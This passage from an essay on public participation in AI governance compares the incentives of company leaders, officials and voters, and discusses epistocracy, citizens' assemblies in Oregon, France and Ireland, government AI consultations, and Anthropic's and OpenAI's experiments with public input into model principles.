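| Company leaders | Profit, prestige and staying ahead of rivals | Playing down harm that would fall on others | Well informed about their own progress, but less candid in public |
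| Officials | Avoiding blame, pleasing the government and keeping future jobs open | Seeing problems as the industry does | Few published forecasts to score |
| Legislators | Re-election | Favouring policies whose costs voters do not notice | Few published forecasts to score |
| Outside technical experts | Reputation and continued access to companies | Blind spots that come from shared training | Too cautious about the speed of progress |
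| The public | Avoiding harm, but with almost no reward for studying | Relying on the same few news sources | The slowest forecasts of any group surveyed |

Lucas and Tasić point out that politicians and officials, like voters, have little incentive to reason well, because their mistakes fall mostly on others. The head of an AI company has a similar problem, since most of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on strangers. Austin adds that money and politics push companies and officials to move quickly. Company staff sometimes resist this pressure. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training after the summer's incidents, and more than 1,300 employees of leading companies called on the US government to support an international slowdown.

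Company insiders seem to have judged the recent acceleration better than outsiders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team had not expected much acceleration and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Anthropic's private estimate in August was close to two times. This is a single case, and METR's figure relies heavily on Anthropic's data, so it is not independent of Anthropic's estimate. The case also shows the problem with leaving decisions to insiders, because the version Anthropic published in August sounded more reassuring than the private one.

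METR was surprised by how fast AI progressed. This is evidence, at least on the speed of progress, against the worry that safety researchers exaggerate the dangers of AI because they have built careers on them. The expert forecasts of spring 2026 also underestimated progress, though by less than the public's.

Officials can be too close to the companies they oversee. In July 2026 Matt Clifford, a former adviser to the British prime minister on AI, told officials he intended to take a job at Anthropic, which Onwurah's letter describes as a global lobbying role. He was then chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds advanced research, much of it on AI. McDonald (2026), the science minister, said officials had agreed safeguards to let him do both jobs, such as staying out of decisions that might benefit Anthropic. Clifford resigned from ARIA four days after the new job became public. Nothing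 here suggests that he misused his position, but an official who hopes for a job in the industry has a reason to avoid angering AI companies.

Legislators answer to the public more directly, so they tend to repeat its mistakes, and they can also exploit them. Lucas and Tasić cite Jonathan Gruber, an economist who advised on President Obama's health care law and later said that its lack of transparency had been a huge political advantage, because voters might have rejected it if they had seen who was paying. Legislators could hide the costs of an AI law in a similar way. Lobbying makes this worse when few voters are watching.

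This comparison favours insiders and experts on technical facts, though it is based on very few forecasts. It shows no such advantage in judging how much risk is acceptable. The public is the only group in the table that includes nearly everyone a mistake would harm, so it is harder for the public as a whole to gain by shifting the harm to others.

### Rule by the better informed

In *Against Democracy* (2016), the philosopher Jason Brennan argues that ignorance can disqualify people from holding power, because everyone has a right to competent decisions from those who rule them. Nobody should go to prison because jurors ignored the evidence, and he sees elections as similar because ignorant voters impose their choice on everyone else. He therefore takes seriously epistocracy, or rule by the better informed. A country could restrict voting to people who pass a test, give them extra votes,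 or let a council of knowledgeable citizens veto bad laws. Brennan would choose between democracy and epistocracy by their results.

Brennan requires decision-makers to reason fairly as well as to be informed, so his argument doesn't justify leaving AI decisions to the companies just because their staff would do best on any test of knowledge. People whose salaries depend on a conclusion often don't reason fairly about it. By his standard, an executive who dismisses inconvenient evidence has no better claim to decide than a voter who has never seen it.

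Defenders of democracy have several replies. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund argues that knowing more than other people does not by itself give anyone the right to rule them. A doctor knows more about surgery than a patient, but still needs the patient's consent. Estlund also warns that an educated group may have biases that nobody has thought to measure, and that these could do more harm than its knowledge does good. This would be a serious worry with a test on AI, because technology workers would probably pass it, and in the Future of Life Institute's survey they were more willing than others to rely on the companies.

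Another reply is that voters need very little knowledge to throw out a government after a disaster, and fear of this gives rulers a reason to use their expertise for the public's benefit. This accountability works for recessions but not for a catastrophe that no election follows, so AI safety is one of the harder cases for defenders of democracy. Landemore's defence of cognitive diversity is a further reply, but it works only if people make different mistakes.

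The power to write the test would also be tempting to abuse. For decades, officials in the American South used literacy tests to stop Black citizens from voting. Brennan has suggested a version of epistocracy that takes nobody's vote away. Everyone would vote and take a factual quiz, and the government would follow an estimate of what the public would have chosen if it were well informed, instead of the actual votes.

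A citizens' assembly aims for much the same result by briefing people instead of adjusting their answers with a formula. It is easier to defend than Brennan's calculation because its members can object to a misleading question and other citizens can see how they reached their verdict. Both methods need someone who knows the relevant facts and is willing to share them. A voter could get full marks on a test of everything published about Anthropic's models without having seen most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

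## Whether governments and companies act on public input

A panel's findings affect AI safety only if someone with power uses them. Voters could use them when voting on a law, ministers when writing one, and companies when training a model. All three have happened, though most of the panels that influenced laws were not about AI.

### One page in the voters' guide

Oregon has an unusually direct link between citizen panels and the electorate. In its Citizens' Initiative Review, established in 2009, a panel of 20 to 24 voters spends four or five days studying an upcoming ballot measure. Members hear from supporters, opponents and neutral experts, then write a one-page statement, which the state prints in its official voter guide.

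*Who Learns from Deliberative Minipublics?* (Ársælsson and Gastil, 2025) pooled experiments on 13 such reviews in five states between 2010 and 2018. The 10,872 respondents were registered voters who intended to vote but had not yet done so. Researchers showed a random group the panel's statement and the others the official guide or nothing. Everyone then judged whether factual claims about the measure were true and said how sure they were. A confident correct answer scored 2, a confident wrong one −2, and "don't know" 0.

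People who read the statement knew more. The share who were confidently right was about 10 percentage points higher for readers than for non-readers among white respondents, and about seven points higher among Hispanic respondents. Asian and Black respondents also gained slightly less than white respondents. Neither prior knowledge nor doubts about deliberation explained the difference. Ársælsson and Gastil suggest that a panel of two dozen Oregonians can include only one or two members of any minority, so minority readers may doubt that it considered their concerns.

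Age, sex, education and interest in politics made no difference to what people learned. People who hardly followed public affairs learned as much from the page as those who followed them most of the time, which is encouraging given concerns about rational ignorance.

Reading a page also costs only about $2 (five minutes at $25 an hour), compared with $400 for the 16 hours of study in the earlier example. Even if the page is only a tenth as likely as full study to correct a vote, a voter who values the right result at $100 for every American would gain $5.50 on average from reading it. A selfish voter would lose almost the whole $2.

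But the researchers showed people the page, whereas real voters have to open the guide. If a quarter of them read the page, a 10-point gain among readers becomes 2.5 points across the electorate. The quiz covered only claims in the statement, so readers may not have understood the rest of the issue any better. Most of the measures were also technical rather than moral. A page like this might help voters understand what an AI testing law requires, but there is less reason to expect it to help them decide how much risk to accept.

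### Lafont's objection

The philosopher Cristina Lafont, in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), argues that panels should not make decisions for everyone else. Panel members change their minds because they have heard the evidence and argued about it, which the rest of the public has not done. A government that follows the panel against majority opinion therefore expects the majority to accept a conclusion that nobody has persuaded them of, which Lafont calls blind deference.

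Lafont points out that members of a random panel usually still disagree at the end, so the panel's vote doesn't show what any given person would think after the same process. If a panel votes 65 to 35 to delay a model, someone who wasn't there cannot tell which side they would have joined. Members chosen by lottery initially resemble the public, but they become less like it as they learn.

The objection largely doesn't apply to Oregon's review. Ársælsson and Gastil note that the review gives voters information without taking authority away from them, so anyone who finds the page unconvincing can ignore it. Lafont herself supports panels that provoke public debate rather than replace it. The dispute is therefore mainly about assemblies whose verdict a government has promised to follow, like the South Korean panel on reactors.

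Defenders of such assemblies can reply that citizens already defer to ministers, parties and newspapers they cannot check, and that a panel whose members have no election to win may deserve more trust than any of these. That seems right, but it justifies deference only by people who know how the organisers chose the members and the experts. Most people would have no more reason to look this up than to study the policy itself.

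Secret evidence makes the problem worse. If a panel cannot publish its main reasons, voters can only trust its conclusions without knowing those reasons, which is the kind of trust Lafont objects to.

### France's climate convention

President Emmanuel Macron set up the Citizens' Convention on Climate after the "yellow vest" protests, which began over a fuel tax. From October 2019 to June 2020, 150 randomly chosen people developed proposals for cutting France's greenhouse gas emissions to at least 40% below 1990 levels by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. Macron promised to send their proposals "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations. Lawyers helped the members write them in a form ministers could use.

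France's Citizens' Convention for Climate produced 149 proposals. Macron rejected three within days and accepted the other 146, but many of those became weaker on their way into law.

| What the convention proposed | What happened |
|---|---|
| End domestic flights where a train takes less than four hours | The law of August 2021 ended them only where a train takes less than two and a half hours |
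| Tax new cars that weigh more than 1,400 kg | The government taxed those above 1,800 kg |
| Hold a referendum on adding environmental protection to Article 1 of the constitution | Macron agreed, but the two houses of parliament could not settle on a wording, and the government dropped it |
| Lower the motorway speed limit to 110 km/h | Macron rejected it |
| Tax large dividends at 4% to pay for the transition | Macron rejected it |

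The members met again in February 2021 to rate the government's response and gave it an average of 3.3 out of 10. Reporterre, an environmental news site, judged in 2021 that the government had taken up only about 10% of their proposals, while ministers also counted those adopted in diluted form.

Macron told critics that a text does not become scripture because 150 citizens wrote it. The principle is hard to dispute, since voters had elected the parliament and not the convention. But he had promised not to filter the convention's proposals, and that promise was much of the reason to attend.

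The delay probably hurt the proposals too. The law came 14 months after the convention finished, which gave airlines, carmakers and advertisers time to lobby while the convention's 150 members had gone back to their jobs. These industries are the kind of small groups with large stakes that Mancur Olson described. Still, France might have passed an even weaker law without the convention, so the dilution does not prove that the convention had no effect.

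### Ireland's referendums

Irish governments have made fewer promises to their assemblies. According to the Citizens' Assembly's official description of the process, *About Citizens' Assemblies*, neither the government nor parliament has to accept a recommendation, but both commit to considering it carefully and replying in public. Voters must then approve any change to the constitution in a referendum.

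| Referendum | What the panel had recommended | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Same-sex marriage, 2015 | Allow it (79% of members) | 62% yes |
| Minimum age for the president, 2015 | Lower it | 73% no |
| Abortion, 2018 | Replace the constitutional ban and let parliament legislate | 66% yes |
| Definition of the family, 2024 | Protect families not based on marriage | 68% no |
| Care in the home, 2024 | Replace the clause on women's duties in the home | 74% no |

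The panel behind the two 2015 votes had 66 citizens, 33 politicians and a chair. The abortion assembly had 99 citizens and a chair.

The votes on marriage and abortion are the best-known successes of citizens' assemblies, but the assemblies did not achieve them alone. Citizen Network's *citizens assemblies and deliberative democracy* credits grassroots movements with starting both changes. Public opinion may also have shifted before the assemblies met. In that case, the assemblies helped by showing nervous politicians that a referendum was winnable, not by changing voters' minds.

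Irish voters accepted one of the convention's proposals and, on the same day, overwhelmingly rejected another on the president's age. This suggests that they do not defer blindly to the convention.

The 2024 defeats are harder to interpret because voters never saw the assembly's version. A parliamentary committee turned the assembly's recommendations into draft amendments, but the government then put forward different wording. The legal scholar Seána Glennon writes in *Mamdani’s New York is listening to its citizens. Why is Ireland not?* that even members of parliament who wanted change reacted to it with disbelief. On care, for example, the assembly wanted to oblige the state to take reasonable measures, but the government's text said only that the state would "strive" to support carers. The defeats therefore do not show that voters rejected what the assembly asked for, though the original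 wording might have lost too.

Irish governments have also ignored several sets of recommendations. Glennon thinks the main fault is that ministers control the whole process, deciding when to hold an assembly, what it discusses and whether to act on the result. In January 2024, a member of the Irish parliament asked when the government would set up the assembly on education it had promised in 2020 (Oireachtas, 2024). Glennon reports that it never did, and that the government's 2025 programme mentions no further assemblies.

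### Ireland's missing assembly on AI

An Irish parliamentary committee has twice asked for a citizens' assembly on AI. The first request, for an assembly on AI, digitalisation and technology, was one of 85 recommendations the committee made in December 2025, according to SCL's *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report* (2025). The committee repeated the request in its second report on June 9, 2026. James Geoghegan, its vice-chair and a member of a governing party, argued in Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that earlier assemblies had "generated real momentum for action".

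A week later, members of parliament questioned the prime minister, Micheál Martin, about the government's AI strategy. He began by describing its 20 objectives and 90 deliverables (Oireachtas, 2026). To deal with AI's effect on jobs, he proposed a forum of government, trade unions and employers, which he announced in October (The Irish Times, *AI will not bring about ‘displacement’ in public service, says Taoiseach*, 2026). The day before, The Irish Times' *Taoiseach to chair new Cabinet AI committee* (2026) described his plan to lead a group of ministers on the regulation and impact of AI.

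Neither body can replace an assembly, which would have brought in people who belonged to neither unions nor employers' groups. Unions and employers were already organised and could reach ministers. On November 3, almost eleven months after the committee's first request, The Irish Times' *Fine Gael considers ‘AI dividend tax credit’ for businesses* (2026) reported that Geoghegan was still proposing an assembly. Ireland has more experience with assemblies than almost any other country, so its slowness suggests that a good record with them does not make a government want another, particularly after an embarrassing defeat.

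### Written consultations on AI

Governments have more often asked the public about AI through written consultations. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, examined three of them.

| | United States, 2024 | Colombia, 2024 | Australia, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | AI models that anyone can download | A national plan for ethical AI | Safe and responsible AI |
| Time to reply | Five weeks | Nine days | Nine weeks |
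| Written replies | 326 | 73 | 510 |
| Replies, relative to population | About one per million people | About one per 700,000 | About one per 50,000 |
| What the government did next | Said it had listened, but did not show how replies shaped its report | Published a final plan six days later with the same structure as the draft | Published a response and set up a temporary expert group |

The theory of rational ignorance would predict these numbers. The American government asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most respondents answered only a few. Colombia released its draft two days before the consultation opened and left it out of the announcement, and one respondent complained that it was hard to find. More than half of the Colombian replies came from academics. Almost three-quarters of the American replies came from individuals, but Aaronson and Moreno think most respondents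 had a stake in whether companies share their models.

Australia did better, partly because it also held a town hall with 345 participants and eleven smaller meetings. The consultation coincided with the final report on Robodebt, a scheme in which the government used an algorithm to unlawfully demand money from welfare recipients. People who have just read about such a scandal need less persuading that the rules for algorithms matter.

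Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments was responsive. This seems right for the United States and Colombia, although the Colombian ministry told the researchers its staff had analysed the comments and included relevant ones. It seems harsh on Australia, whose response matched public concerns to specific measures and cited an anonymous individual as well as Salesforce and the Insurance Council. However, a new committee is one of the easiest things for a government to concede, and Australia's expert group existed only until September 2024.

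Such cases are hard to judge because officials may change their minds without saying so, or quote the comments that support what they had already planned. A better test would be to compare the draft with the final text and identify the changes that only the public had requested, and Colombia's plan would do badly on it.

The public seems to expect governments to make little use of its input. Aaronson and Moreno cite an OECD survey in which only 32% of people thought their government would be likely to adopt opinions from a consultation. People who doubt that anyone will use their reply have even less reason to read the consultation document first. Governments can also take a long time to respond to formal inquiries. An Australian Senate committee that had taken submissions on AI published its final report in November 2024, but the Australian Government (2026) did not respond until April 1,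 2026, after several more generations of AI models had come out.

### Collective Constitutional AI

Companies can act on public input without passing a law. Anthropic trains its models partly with Constitutional AI, a method in which written principles guide training. In 2023, it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project on an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI to find out what would happen if the public wrote the principles.

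1. A survey company recruited about 1,000 American adults, chosen to resemble the population in age, sex, income and region.
2. They went to Polis, a website for large online consultations, and saw short statements about how a chatbot should behave. They voted to agree, disagree or pass, and could add statements for others to vote on. Altogether they contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.
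3. Polis sorted the voters into two groups with different patterns of opinion. The researchers kept statements that both groups supported, removed duplicates and merged similar ideas.
4. They rewrote the statements as instructions a model could use to compare two answers, such as to choose the answer that is more balanced.
5. Anthropic trained one model on these public principles and another on principles its own staff had written. Each model revised its answers in the light of its principles, then learned from an AI's judgements of which answers followed them better.
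6. The researchers put both models through the same tests.

The third step protects minorities. To score a statement, Polis in effect multiplies together the shares of each group that agree with it. Suppose there are two groups, and one contains 85% of the voters. If 90% of the large group and 80% of the small one agree with a statement, its score is 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. If 99% of the large group but only 40% of the small one agree, the score is about 0.40. The first statement scores higher, even though the second has slightly more support overall (90% compared with 88.5%).

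This rule favours principles that few people dislike. In the real exercise, it excluded a statement that AI should put the common good above individual rights and another that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare. A decision about AI risk could depend on either view. Because the process discards statements people disagree about, a company can't use it to learn how much freedom people would give up for safety.

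About half of the ideas in the public's principles overlapped with those in Anthropic's. The public emphasized objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities more. The model trained on the public's principles and the one trained on Anthropic's did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people who talked to them found them equally helpful and harmless. The public's model showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories, such as age, disability and nationality. The two models reflected similar political views.

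The experiment shows that a company can use public opinion to train a model without making it less capable. It is weaker evidence that the public knows best. Participants had no briefing or discussion, so the result reflects what they already thought, not what they would want if they were better informed. Anthropic's staff also made many choices, such as which statements to merge and how to word the instructions. Nobody asked the participants when Anthropic should release a model or how dangerous it could be.

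### OpenAI's grants and survey

OpenAI's 2023 programme for public input, Democratic Inputs to AI, gave each of its ten teams $100,000. One team tried video discussions run by AI, and another worked on ways to find statements that fairly represent a whole group. The teams reported that opinions often changed from day to day, that people without good internet access were hard to reach, and that seeking agreement could hide disagreement. In January 2024 OpenAI said it would set up a team called Collective Alignment to build on the work.

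The new team's main result came in August 2025. The team asked roughly 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank several possible answers to sensitive questions and explain their choices. It then compared their rankings with those implied by the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. Participants mostly agreed with the Spec. Where they disagreed, the team worked out what change would satisfy them and asked colleagues to accept or reject it.

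OpenAI adopted some of the changes and explained why it rejected others. For instance, participants were willing to let its models write political messages tailored to particular groups on a large scale, but the company refused because of the risk. It agreed with them in principle that adults should be able to get erotic writing, but said it had more work to do first.

OpenAI's refusal over political messages shows why acting on public input is not always an improvement. Mass political persuasion could harm people who never use ChatGPT, and participants who ranked a few answers had little reason to think about that. OpenAI may well have been right to refuse. But its own staff decided which requests were too risky, and they could also reject a sensible but inconvenient request.

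### What changed in the models people use

Public input has changed deployed models in small ways. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from Collective Constitutional AI, a project in which ordinary people voted on principles for an AI model. The added principle was about respecting disability rights. The model trained on the public's full list remained an experiment.

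Anthropic's January 2026 constitution replaced short lists of principles with a long explanation of the values and judgement the company wants Claude to have. A small internal team wrote it, with the philosopher Amanda Askell as the main author. Landemore objects that the tens of millions of people who talk to Claude had no part in it, and she asks Anthropic to open the next revision to them.

OpenAI edited its Model Spec in response to the 2025 survey. The edits show what the company wants from its models, but researchers would have to compare a model's answers before and after to find out whether its behaviour changed. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation, and retired much of its detailed guidance on style. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it explained that more capable models need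 judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, a reason based on the models' capabilities rather than on survey evidence of what people wanted.

Revisions like these make public input fragile. A principle that a thousand people voted for can be absorbed into a general statement about good judgement two years later, without anyone deciding to overrule the voters. Legislation can be revised in the same way, as the Colorado AI Act was within months of the deliberative poll about it.

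All of these documents are about how a model should treat people who use it. The public has had no comparable influence on the companies' safety frameworks, which set out the tests a model must pass and what happens if it fails. Public input has so far had the most influence where companies could accept it at the least expense. Changing how a chatbot treats users costs a company very little, while a company that delays a release could lose billions of dollars and its lead over rivals.

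### What made uptake more likely

Three features seem to have helped: a promise made in advance, a narrow question and a duty to reply. The table compares six cases.

| Case | Promise in advance | Question | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, reactors | To follow the result | Finish two reactors or not | The president followed it |
| France, climate | To pass proposals on "without filter" | How to cut emissions by 40% | Parliament and ministers weakened many of the proposals |
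| Ireland, abortion | To reply | Whether to change one part of the constitution | Referendum, then a new law |
| Ireland, gender equality | To reply | A broad range of issues | The government reworded two proposals and voters rejected them |
| Australia, AI | None | What to do about AI risks in general | A temporary expert group |
| Anthropic, 2023 | None | How a chatbot should behave | One principle in a deployed model |

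Six cases are too few to separate the effects of the three features, and governments choose those features for their own reasons. For example, a minister who expects a welcome answer can safely promise to follow it. South Korea is the strongest evidence that a promise can bind a government, because President Moon had campaigned against the reactors but his government still resumed building them.

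Macron made a similar promise and kept much less of it, probably in part because the French question was broader. Everyone in South Korea could see whether work on the reactors had resumed, so Moon could not have broken his promise unnoticed. To check on Macron, a French voter had to compare 149 proposals with a long law and many regulations, and hardly anyone had a reason to do that. Rational ignorance therefore weakens governments' follow-through on public recommendations as well as voting, because a government can safely dilute a recommendation if few people will notice.

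The drawback of a narrow question is that whoever writes it decides what the panel can't address. South Korea reduced this problem by also asking its panel about nuclear power in the long run. An AI panel could likewise answer yes or no on whether to release one model, then say separately how strict the rules should be for the next one.

A duty to reply is the weakest of the three but the easiest to get, since officials keep their power to refuse. In the German-speaking part of Belgium, a permanent council of citizens chooses topics for assemblies, and Glennon notes that parliament must engage with the assemblies' recommendations and respond fully. Because citizens choose the topics, the government also can't avoid awkward subjects. Ireland's duty is looser. In a debate reproduced in Ó Cathasaigh's *Citizens’ Assembly on Education*, a member of parliament worried about reports "idly left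 on a shelf". The assembly on biodiversity loss reported in spring 2023, and its chair welcomed the government's reply in November 2024, according to the Citizens' Assembly.

A reply that takes a year and a half would be useless for frontier AI, because the company would already have released the model and probably several successors. The duty to reply would need a deadline before the release to matter. The company could still release the model against the panel's advice, but it would have to publish its reasons while a regulator had time to stop the release.
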